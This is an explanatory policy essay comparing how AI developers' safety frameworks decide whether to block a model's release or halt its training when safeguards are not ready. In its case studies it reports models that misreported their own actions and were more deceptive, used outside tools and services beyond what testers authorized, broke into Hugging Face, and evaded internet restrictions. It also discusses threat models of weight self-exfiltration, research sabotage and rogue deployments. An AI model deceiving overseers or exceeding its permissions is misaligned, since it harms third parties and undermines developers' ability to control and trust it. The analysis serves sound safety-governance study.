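# Blocking Release or Halting Training: What AI Developers Stop When Safeguards Are Not Ready

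## The stages of a model's life at which a safety requirement can apply

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if one of its models becomes able to cause severe harm, for example by helping a novice build a biological weapon. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the frameworks by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

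Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. The companies differ on what should stop if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Some promise only to hold back the release. Others promise to stop training too, at least above a higher threshold, and some have promised to halt training and later withdrawn that promise. Understanding these differences requires knowing what happens to a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

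### From first training run to general release

A model's life begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the strengths of its connections to improve its predictions. These strengths, called weights, are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The developer also saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints, so usable versions exist well before training ends. During pre-training, the model only processes data and takes no actions. The engineers running the training, the administrators of the computing cluster, and anyone who has broken into the cluster can access the model at this stage.

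In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the developer wants an agent (a system that plans and carries out many steps with little supervision), the tasks involve tools such as a code interpreter, a file system or a web connection. The model can then act on files and other systems while it is still in training, and how much it can affect depends on how well the developer has isolated the training environment.

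This later training has also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, reports that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training, the work that follows pre-training, and from extra computation at the time of use. Before that, they came mostly from bigger models and more data. A developer who tested a model only at the end of pre-training would miss a growing share of its final capabilities.

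The next stage is evaluation, when in-house testers, sometimes alongside outside groups, test the model for dangerous abilities. They often test a more dangerous version than the one customers will get. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may look weaker than it is, so OpenAI's framework provides for tests on a version that almost never refuses. Testers also connect the model to tools and supporting software to bring out its full ability.

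The weights are in storage throughout these stages. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that merely storing a powerful model's weights can pose an unacceptable risk, because somebody may steal them. Staff and software with the right permissions can access the file, as can an intruder who obtains those permissions.

Then the developer's own staff start to work with the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. The term here means practical work, such as writing code or running experiments, not testing. The users may be the whole company (including contractors), a few chosen teams, or only the leadership. They may also be other AI systems. Some staff may have a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request,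 and the model may have permission to read and change the company's code and launch computing jobs. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is conjecture, since companies disclose little about internal use, but they established that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

External deployment usually begins with a partner company, government testers or a small group of trusted users. They normally send requests to the developer's servers and don't receive the weights. General release gives the same access to anyone with an account. A developer can also publish the weights, after which it cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards far more easily.

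Real development does not follow this sequence neatly. Staff may use one checkpoint for daily work while an RL run improves the next, and training can resume after release. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard stages for compatibility with existing rules, but acknowledges that agents make the stages harder to separate and that tests before deployment are a poor guide to what agents do in operation. A requirement that applies "before deployment" therefore needs a definition of deployment and a date.

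### Four ways to do harm

The best-known risk is misuse by outside users, such as a customer getting the model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. If that were the only risk, testing before release would be roughly enough. METR compares such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the danger is mainly to the consumer and begins with the sale. Its post also lists dangers that begin before a model is released.

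One risk is theft of the model's weights. A criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or a competitor could copy them and run the model on its own machines, outside the developer's control. Another is insider misuse, meaning harmful use of the model by people with authorized access. An employee might use the model directly for his own ends or, in an example from Stix and colleagues, tamper with the training of the next model so that later versions inherit a hidden loyalty to him.

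The last is unauthorized model action, in which a model acts outside the scope it was given without a human asking it to. It might sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's hardware, and METR notes that this could happen even during training. In early 2026 METR studied agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

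The categories overlap in some cases. An employee who sells the weights is both an insider and a thief, and a model that copies its own weights to an outside server produces much the same result as theft. But each case involves a different actor and a different safeguard that might stop it.

### What the safeguards protect

Misuse safeguards act on exchanges between users and the model. They include trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. They are best suited to external deployment, although a company can also keep them on for its own staff. METR notes that they work only while the developer controls the weights.

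Security controls limit who can copy the weights or learn the company's research secrets, and what the company's systems, including the model, can access. They matter as soon as training produces a checkpoint worth stealing. Developers usually grade these controls by the kind of attacker they should withstand. For example, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, calls for protection against most cybercrime organizations and insiders once a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, and against the top-priority operations of state hacking groups once a model can automate AI research.

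Monitoring and alignment evidence concern the model's own conduct. Monitoring means recording and reviewing what the model does, while alignment evidence bears on whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. A company may use both in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a stated activity with the model is acceptably safe. In METR's template, the argument can be that the model is unable to do the harm, that controls would stop it, or that its goals would not lead it to try.

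The template gives each kind of safeguard its own deadline. Security must be ready before the company develops a model that reaches the threshold. For a model that can automate AI research, a published alignment plan and a safety case must be ready before internal deployment. Safeguards against weapons misuse are not required until external deployment. A company that followed the template could be on time with one safeguard and late with another, so the meaning of "our safeguards are not ready" would depend on which safeguard was late. Many of the template's details are placeholders, and no company has to adopt it.

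### What a company can stop

A developer that finds itself late has four restrictions to choose from, alone or together.

| Restriction | What stops | What may go on |
|---|---|---|
| Release block | Access by anybody outside the company | Training, testing, internal use |
| Block on internal use | Practical work with the model by staff and company software | Training and testing |
| Training halt | Further training, within a scope the company has to define | Testing and use of versions that already exist |
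| Isolation or deletion of weights | Access from outside a closed network, or all use of the model | Work inside that network, or training of other models |

Weights need their own restriction because they remain after training ends. METR points out that training is harder to reverse than deployment because a company can withdraw a model from its customers or staff, but once it has trained the model, it has something worth stealing, even if it never trains again. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, Anthropic could move the weights to a single-purpose isolated network as an interim measure if security fell short, and would delete them if no interim measure was enough.

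"Halting training" is the most ambiguous of the four phrases. It can mean stopping a single run, such as one in which something went wrong, while other runs continue. It can mean stopping one type of training, such as RL with internet access, while pre-training of the next model continues. Or it can mean stopping all training of models above a given level of capability. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises to pause further capabilities development of "the model" whose security is inadequate. Read literally, that would allow the company to stop work on one model and immediately begin a larger one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy prevented this by committing the company not to train any model of comparable or greater capability, and to check for this by measuring new models during pre-training. METR's template is equally broad.

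The template also limits the halt to improvements in general capabilities, which seems to allow training that only makes a model safer. A halt on all training would prevent safety fixes that require training.

The trigger for a halt also varies. Under the template, a developer must halt if it fails to confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting an evaluation. Magic, a developer of coding models, would stop if its models exceeded certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous abilities were ready, regardless of what those tests later showed.

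### The "or" in the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a common promise. The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them, and four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and each company agreed to publish a framework with its own thresholds. The central promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep risks below those thresholds, according to the copy in AGORA, a policy archive (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

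In ordinary English, a promise not to do one thing or another rules out both. Many people read the companies' promise that way. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until the companies can make them safe. The trade press reported that the firms would stop further development, as in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

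A company can find some support in the surrounding text, though, for a narrower reading in which it stops only the activity that carries the excess risk. Signatories may define their thresholds partly by deployment context, so a company could define intolerable risk purely by what a released model might do, and a model it kept in-house would never cross the threshold. Signatories must assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The commitments mention security for unreleased weights and safeguards against insider threats, but they have no separate rule for internal use and don't say whether a halt would extend beyond the dangerous model to similar ones.

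Later rules specify more carefully which activities they cover. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories commit to proceed with a model's development, its placing on the market "and/or" its use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally", but this requirement does not oblige them to halt either activity.

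### How many companies promise which halt

METR treats conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements of a framework, each with its own rationale. Halting deployment keeps third parties from exploiting a dangerous ability. Halting development matters when a company cannot protect the model's weights from theft. It also matters because developers may be able to detect and correct some problems, such as a model that deceives them about its goals, only during training.

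By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have both kinds of condition. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere has neither.

The count of eight is generous, and it reflects policies as of December 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that METR read. NVIDIA is included because it refers to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary", though it does not explain when that would be. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes the same passage under both headings. The passage gives examples of when the company will consider a model's risk acceptable for "further development or deployment", and readers have to infer that development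 or deployment would otherwise stop.

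## The case for blocking release while training continues

Google DeepMind sets out the release-block position in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Once a model could help people do severe harm, the company requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". OpenAI does much the same for models in its High tier, the lower of its two capability thresholds.

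Google DeepMind's framework and the public statements of OpenAI staff together contain most of the argument for blocking release while training continues, though Google DeepMind doesn't set out its reasons as a single argument. The argument has four parts: large-scale misuse requires outside users, developers have to build and test safeguards on the actual model, a company can widen access in steps and withdraw it, and stopping training would cause delay without protecting any user.

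### Four claims and the objections to them

A model that can help with weapons or cyberattacks causes harm when people misuse it. Before release, its users are employees, and the company can check their backgrounds and restrict their access. Google DeepMind judges that such baseline controls are effective against insider misuse at its current thresholds. After release, the users may include anyone who can open an account, so the company needs safeguards against misuse.

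The claim about outside users is sound for misuse by customers, but it leaves out theft and anything a model does on its own, for which Google DeepMind has separate rules. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse includes harm done with stolen models, and a model can be stolen before it is released. Some harm doesn't require a malicious user. During an internal test in July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (MacRumors, 2026).

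The argument that developers need the actual model to build its safeguards is easier to defend. Google DeepMind develops safeguards iteratively. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds monitoring, has testers attack the result, and fixes the weaknesses they find. The company says it cannot always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. Because some of this work is itself training, a developer that stopped all training at the threshold would have a dangerous model that it could not teach to refuse.

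This justifies safety training, though, but not training that makes the model more capable. METR's template for developers allows safety training while halting capability training. A model that stayed the same would also be easier to test, because further training can change the behaviour testers have just measured. And a developer can start on safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. In 2024 Google DeepMind planned to set its early-warning tests so that a model would trigger them three months of fine-tuning, or a sixfold increase in effective compute, before it reached a threshold. Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computation.

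OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a company can widen access in steps. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber functions. The early restriction was meant to give businesses a chance to fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Google DeepMind similarly treats a small, private deployment as potentially much less risky than a public one, and it may revise its safeguards when incidents after release reveal a problem.

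Withdrawing access stops further use, but it cannot undo a break-in or take back instructions that a user has copied. A step that lasts only days also gives the company little time to learn from it. The standard for each step can also slip as other companies release their own models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival already sells a similar model with few safeguards. That may be correct for any single release, but if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and no single company can then remove the capability from public use.

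The claim about the downsides of a halt is the most contested. Misuse safeguards add no protection against someone who has no access to the model, and a halt delays research and useful products. Google DeepMind weighs "costs to innovation" when it recommends security levels, and it argues that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That argument is about safeguards, not halts, but it extends naturally to a company that stops while its rivals continue.

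However, a halt can protect people who are not users. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's test, was not a customer for the model. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the breach to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. In August, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought that blocking the release was not enough, and it used the lost time to add safeguards that it needed for the training itself.

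### What Google DeepMind requires, and for which activity

Google DeepMind built its framework around critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities with which a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm in a particular way. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Two others concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher one when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

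Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

The company then sets two kinds of conditions. Security mitigations are controls on the model's weights, and deployment mitigations cover safeguards against misuse and checks on the model's own behavior. The mitigations a model needs depend on the threshold it has reached and what the company wants to do with it.

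| Threshold reached | Further training | Ordinary internal use | High-risk internal use | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation) | Security | Security | Security | Security and deployment mitigations |
| AI research, or stealth and situational awareness | Security | Security | Security and deployment mitigations | Security and deployment mitigations |

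Version 3.1 can do more than block release. Poor security could in principle stop training, although missing misuse safeguards never would. In practice the company has a lot of discretion. For the critical levels, it can apply the security level it recommends, or judge its existing security adequate, for instance because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

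Google DeepMind's wording is also stricter for deployment than for training. It states that external deployments and high-risk internal ones "take place only after" an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. For training, it lists conditions under which it will deem further development acceptable, but doesn't commit to stopping if a model doesn't meet them.

The security levels are recommendations based on a graded scale from RAND, a research organization. For the misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that could automate it. The framework's text is weaker than the description in the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which says the company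 commits to the higher standard for misuse. The company reserves the right to adjust the levels. It also argues that they will work only if the entire field applies them, and that the field as a whole must take on level 4 in particular.

The safety case is a firmer requirement. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google's governance body must review a safety case before any external deployment, while at a tracked level an assessment of the remaining risk is enough. For release to a small group of trusted testers, the company may skip its full capability assessment if the governance body finds the risk acceptable even assuming the model has crossed a threshold. Google makes all these decisions internally. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims to" share relevant information with governments but does not promise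 to.

For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the same review applies to some internal uses. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covered "large scale" internal deployments. Version 3.1 instead covers "high-risk" ones, meaning uses that could enable severe harm, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. Risk is probably a better test than scale, because a small team that lets a model rewrite the company's access controls could do more damage than thousands of employees who use it to summarize documents.

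However, a model reaches the lower research threshold only when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development. Much of that use would presumably be internal, so the review could come after the deployment it was supposed to precede. The company has two partial remedies, neither of which stops training: alert thresholds set slightly below the critical levels, and the stealth level, which may bring a model under review earlier.

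### From "would put on hold" to no mention of a hold

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 17 May 2024, said that if a model triggered the early-warning tests before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Because the company could choose additional protocols instead, this was not a promise to halt. But the stated purpose was to ensure that models would not reach a critical level without appropriate security. Read strictly, that would require training to stop short of the threshold if the security was late.

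*DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the week before the Seoul summit, criticized DeepMind's framework for containing no commitments and hardly connecting the company's safety practices to its test results. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

Google DeepMind (2025) softened the sentence in version 2.0, released in February 2025. The company wrote that if readily available mitigations might not be sufficient, its response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold until it could apply adequate ones.

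In Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the hold and did not explain the deletion. The company replaced it with a summary of when it will deem a model's risk acceptable, introduced with the words "if, for example". Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the listed conditions now look like a definite test rather than a set of examples. It does not restore the hold, however, so the company is now more exact about the conditions a model should meet but less explicit about what it will do when a model doesn't meet them.

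The testing schedule has moved in the same direction. In 2024 the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.1 it still runs checks during development "as appropriate", but the definite deadline for a full assessment is a new model's first external deployment. This schedule suits a release block but would work poorly for a training halt, because the company might not discover that a model had crossed a threshold until the model was almost ready for release.

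The requirements have generally loosened, but not those on internal use. Version 1.0's stronger levels of protection included monitoring and restrictions on staff access, but it did not specify which thresholds required those levels. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which left out internal use and, apparently, releases to a few selected customers. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 extended the requirement to external deployments in general and to some internal ones.

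### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release and a reusable base

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in statements to the press.

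The model wrote better than its predecessor and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But in internal tests it was more deceptive and did not always report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond the tasks testers had authorized, sometimes using outside tools and services without asking. Jain described a trade-off in all safety and alignment work. As Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* explained it, OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task becomes difficult.

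Jain also defended the distinction between release and development. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relayed the statement from CNBC. This is a developer's own statement of the release-block position, but Jain was describing an internal standard rather than a published capability threshold, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short.

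OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems, keep the same base model for later members of the GPT-6 family and apply RL that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This is good evidence that developers have to build safeguards on the actual model, because the faults lay in how the model pursued its tasks and OpenAI's remedy was more training. It also shows why safety training and capability training are hard to separate. An RL run that teaches a model when to persist and when to stop and ask may affect both how useful it is and how safe it is.

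However, days before it cancelled the release, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. That pause was still in force when OpenAI cancelled the release, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI told reporters that the two decisions were separate. Shelving the model therefore did not itself require a training halt, but the existing pause may have delayed some of the planned RL.

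On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had by then resumed training with its models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model reached the Critical level in cyber capabilities and was OpenAI's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The Russian-language technology site InfoCity reported these ratings in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and also reported that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. GPT-6.2 may well have the same base as the cancelled model, but neither article confirms this or gives test results that would show whether OpenAI had fixed the deception.

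A supporter of release blocks could reasonably count the cancellation of GPT-6.1's launch as a success. Customers never received a model that misreported its own actions, and OpenAI shipped a replacement within two months. The cancellation protected customers, but a model that exceeds its authority can also do damage while its developer trains and tests it, and cancelling a launch does not prevent that. If staff used GPT-6.1 for practical work, the cancellation did not protect the company's systems either.

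### Claude Mythos Preview: release to a chosen few

Anthropic partially blocked the release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, giving access to selected organizations but not the general public. In August, MacRumors still described Mythos as available only to select companies, with Apple among Anthropic's partners. It said this was because Mythos can find serious software vulnerabilities and could also exploit them. That explanation is not a quotation from Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence of the company's reasoning than Jain's statements are of OpenAI's.

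This kind of restriction gives defenders a head start, because a software company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own products before attackers get a similarly strong tool. This requires training to go far enough to produce the model, so the case favours restricting access over halting training early. Semafor saw the same pattern in OpenAI's later rollout of GPT-6 Astra. The restriction on Mythos did not commit Anthropic to stop developing models, and by November it had a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the market.

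The head start is useful only if companies can repair flaws as fast as AI models find them. Apple recently limited submissions to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because it was struggling with the volume. Giving more defenders access would not help much if there are too few engineers to check and fix the flaws they find. To give defenders a real advantage, a developer would have to widen access only as repairs progress, which depends on the software companies rather than on how ready the model is.

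## The case for halting development only above a higher threshold

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), a model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs misuse safeguards before release, but training can continue in the meantime. If a model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, OpenAI has said it will also halt development.

OpenAI separates the two thresholds by how new the danger is. A High model significantly increases the risk of a kind of severe harm that people can already cause. A Critical model brings a meaningful risk of severe harm by a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

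### What OpenAI requires at each tier

The framework covers three kinds of capability, and the requirements at High differ between them.

| Capability | A model is High if it | Requirements at High | A model is Critical if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
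| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
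| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the Critical level, every row has essentially the same instruction. OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

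The security controls apply while OpenAI is developing a High model. They include layered network defences, strict limits on who can access the model, and regular audits by outside firms.

Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that might do harm on its own. OpenAI could argue, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it in time, or that it has no access to the systems it would need. Only the cyber row requires these safeguards because, according to OpenAI, a model that is skilled at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitors the company uses to control every other risk.

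For self-improvement at the High level, OpenAI's framework requires only security controls. This is surprisingly little, because a model that works like a research engineer will probably do much of its work inside OpenAI, with access to the company's code. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" to models that are High or Critical in any category and can carry out long operations without human direction. Such a report could address the risks of internal use, but it isn't a firm requirement.

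### What would end a halt

The halt lasts "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The natural reading is that OpenAI has to write down which safeguards would be good enough, which it could do without installing any of them. The cyber row supports this reading, because there OpenAI has to specify "standards".

The rest of the document is stricter. OpenAI writes in several places that Critical models need safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whatever the plans for release. The two passages are consistent if OpenAI must first define the standard and then meet it before continuing development, which is probably what the company intended. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, repeats the requirement for safeguards during development and doesn't mention a halt.

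In April 2025, OpenAI had no safeguards standard for Critical models. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models. If a model had reached Critical that month, development would have had to halt immediately, at least until OpenAI wrote the standard.

Version 2 also has no clear procedure for restarting. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or call for different conditions or stronger safeguards. These options all concern a proposed deployment, not whether to resume training. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

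### What counts as further development

OpenAI does not define "further development" in version 2, so the clause leaves open whether safety training would have to stop and whether the company could start on a larger model.

The framework also leaves unclear whether staff could keep using a Critical model while its training was on hold. Section 4.4 is titled "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but its text requires safeguards only "during development" and does not mention internal use. Since OpenAI requires these safeguards regardless of external deployment, the most sensible reading is that "development" covers everything before release, including practical work by staff. A halt would then be very broad, and OpenAI would have had good reason to say so explicitly.

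Section 4.4 also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical but that have not yet done so. OpenAI says these models present severe dangers and require additional safety and security controls during development, but it does not say that a forecast triggers the halt. Such a model could therefore continue training under tighter controls, and the table's halt would apply only once it reached Critical.

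OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had applied that version to Astra by pausing only the internal activities that fell short of new security requirements, which fits the view that adequate safeguards can lift or prevent a halt.

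### The stricter trigger of 2023

The two tiers in Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework come from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model from low to critical on four kinds of risk, with and without mitigations. It could deploy a model only if the score with mitigations was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

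OpenAI was more explicit in 2023 about what a halt would stop. It defined development as all activities that enhance the technology, but said a halt should not prevent work that made a model safer. Training for greater capability could continue only if the company could reasonably assure itself that this was safe.

A forecast was also enough to stop training. In the beta's worked example, staff discover a better way of prompting models and, after updating their projections, expect a model now in training to reach critical cyber risk within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until mitigations can keep the risk at high or below, and outside auditors, if it can find qualified ones, check the result before training takes the model past the critical threshold. The company also planned to run its tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

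The beta measured mitigations in a seriously flawed way. Evaluators were to repeat the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. A model that refused to answer would get a low score even if it still had the dangerous knowledge, and someone who stole the model might be able to train the refusals away. OpenAI called this approach flawed when it switched to assessing each safeguard separately in version 2.

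OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could copy itself out past OpenAI's security, or survive and replicate on the open internet. In version 2, replication is a "research category", which OpenAI studies but which does not require a halt. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that society could not handle, on OpenAI's behalf, a model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. But OpenAI lowered the cyber threshold, so a model can reach Critical sooner. The beta required a model to exploit flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires this only in many hardened critical systems.

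### Why keep the halt for Critical models

The argument for two tiers depends on how each kind of harm would occur. At the High threshold, OpenAI worries that a biology model would give many novices an ability they lacked, making attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. This harm requires many users, and blocking release keeps the model away from nearly all of them.

At the Critical threshold, one user or one copy of a model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI writes that a single actor could do so with a Critical cyber model, and it lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. A model that fully automated AI research could improve so quickly that OpenAI's oversight no longer worked, and the company could lose control of it. Both dangers could arise before the model has any customers, so safeguards added only at release would come too late.

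A rule that halts training at High would also stop it much of the time. OpenAI was already preparing for High biological capability in June 2025, and it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If every such rating stopped training until all the safeguards were ready, the company would lose months over dangers that a release block and good security could largely contain. It would be under strong pressure to raise the threshold, dispute the test results or drop the rule. A rule that rarely requires a halt is more likely to survive the first long delay it causes.

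The lower tier also gives the company time to prepare. In the self-improvement row, OpenAI says a Critical model will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and the company needs to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. With a single threshold, the company would have to stop development as soon as it got its first formal warning.

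This is a good argument for having a higher tier, but a weaker one for putting nearly all the development safeguards there, because it assumes that High models are fairly safe as long as they stay inside the company and nobody steals them.

### Three weaknesses in the two-tier rule

#### How much safety is sufficient

OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no maximum probability or required level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after version 2, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use and found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But the critique's main complaint was that the sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

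The complaint is fair, and it applies even more to halting training than to blocking release. Outsiders can test a released product even if the standard for releasing it was vague, but they may never see the model or its safeguards if OpenAI decides that the safeguards are good enough to resume training. OpenAI also asks its advisory group to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This is reasonable in most cases, but it favours nearly any alternative over a halt when the evidence is unclear.

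#### Whether OpenAI would notice in time

A halt above a threshold is useful only if the company notices that a model has crossed it. In version 2, OpenAI requires every covered model to take a set of automated tests before deployment. During development, it will test a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The beta scheduled tests at every doubling of effective compute, regardless of forecasts.

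One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a fivefold speed-up in progress that lasts several months, so the company cannot confirm it until months after the speed-up begins. In OpenAI's example, a generation of progress takes four weeks, so after three months the company would have a model about three generations ahead of the one that first deserved attention. The other definition, a superhuman research scientist, should give an earlier warning, but the framework does not specify a test for it.

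Forecasts can also fail. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had assigned forecasting to a dedicated Preparedness team, which was to report every month. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team that same July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

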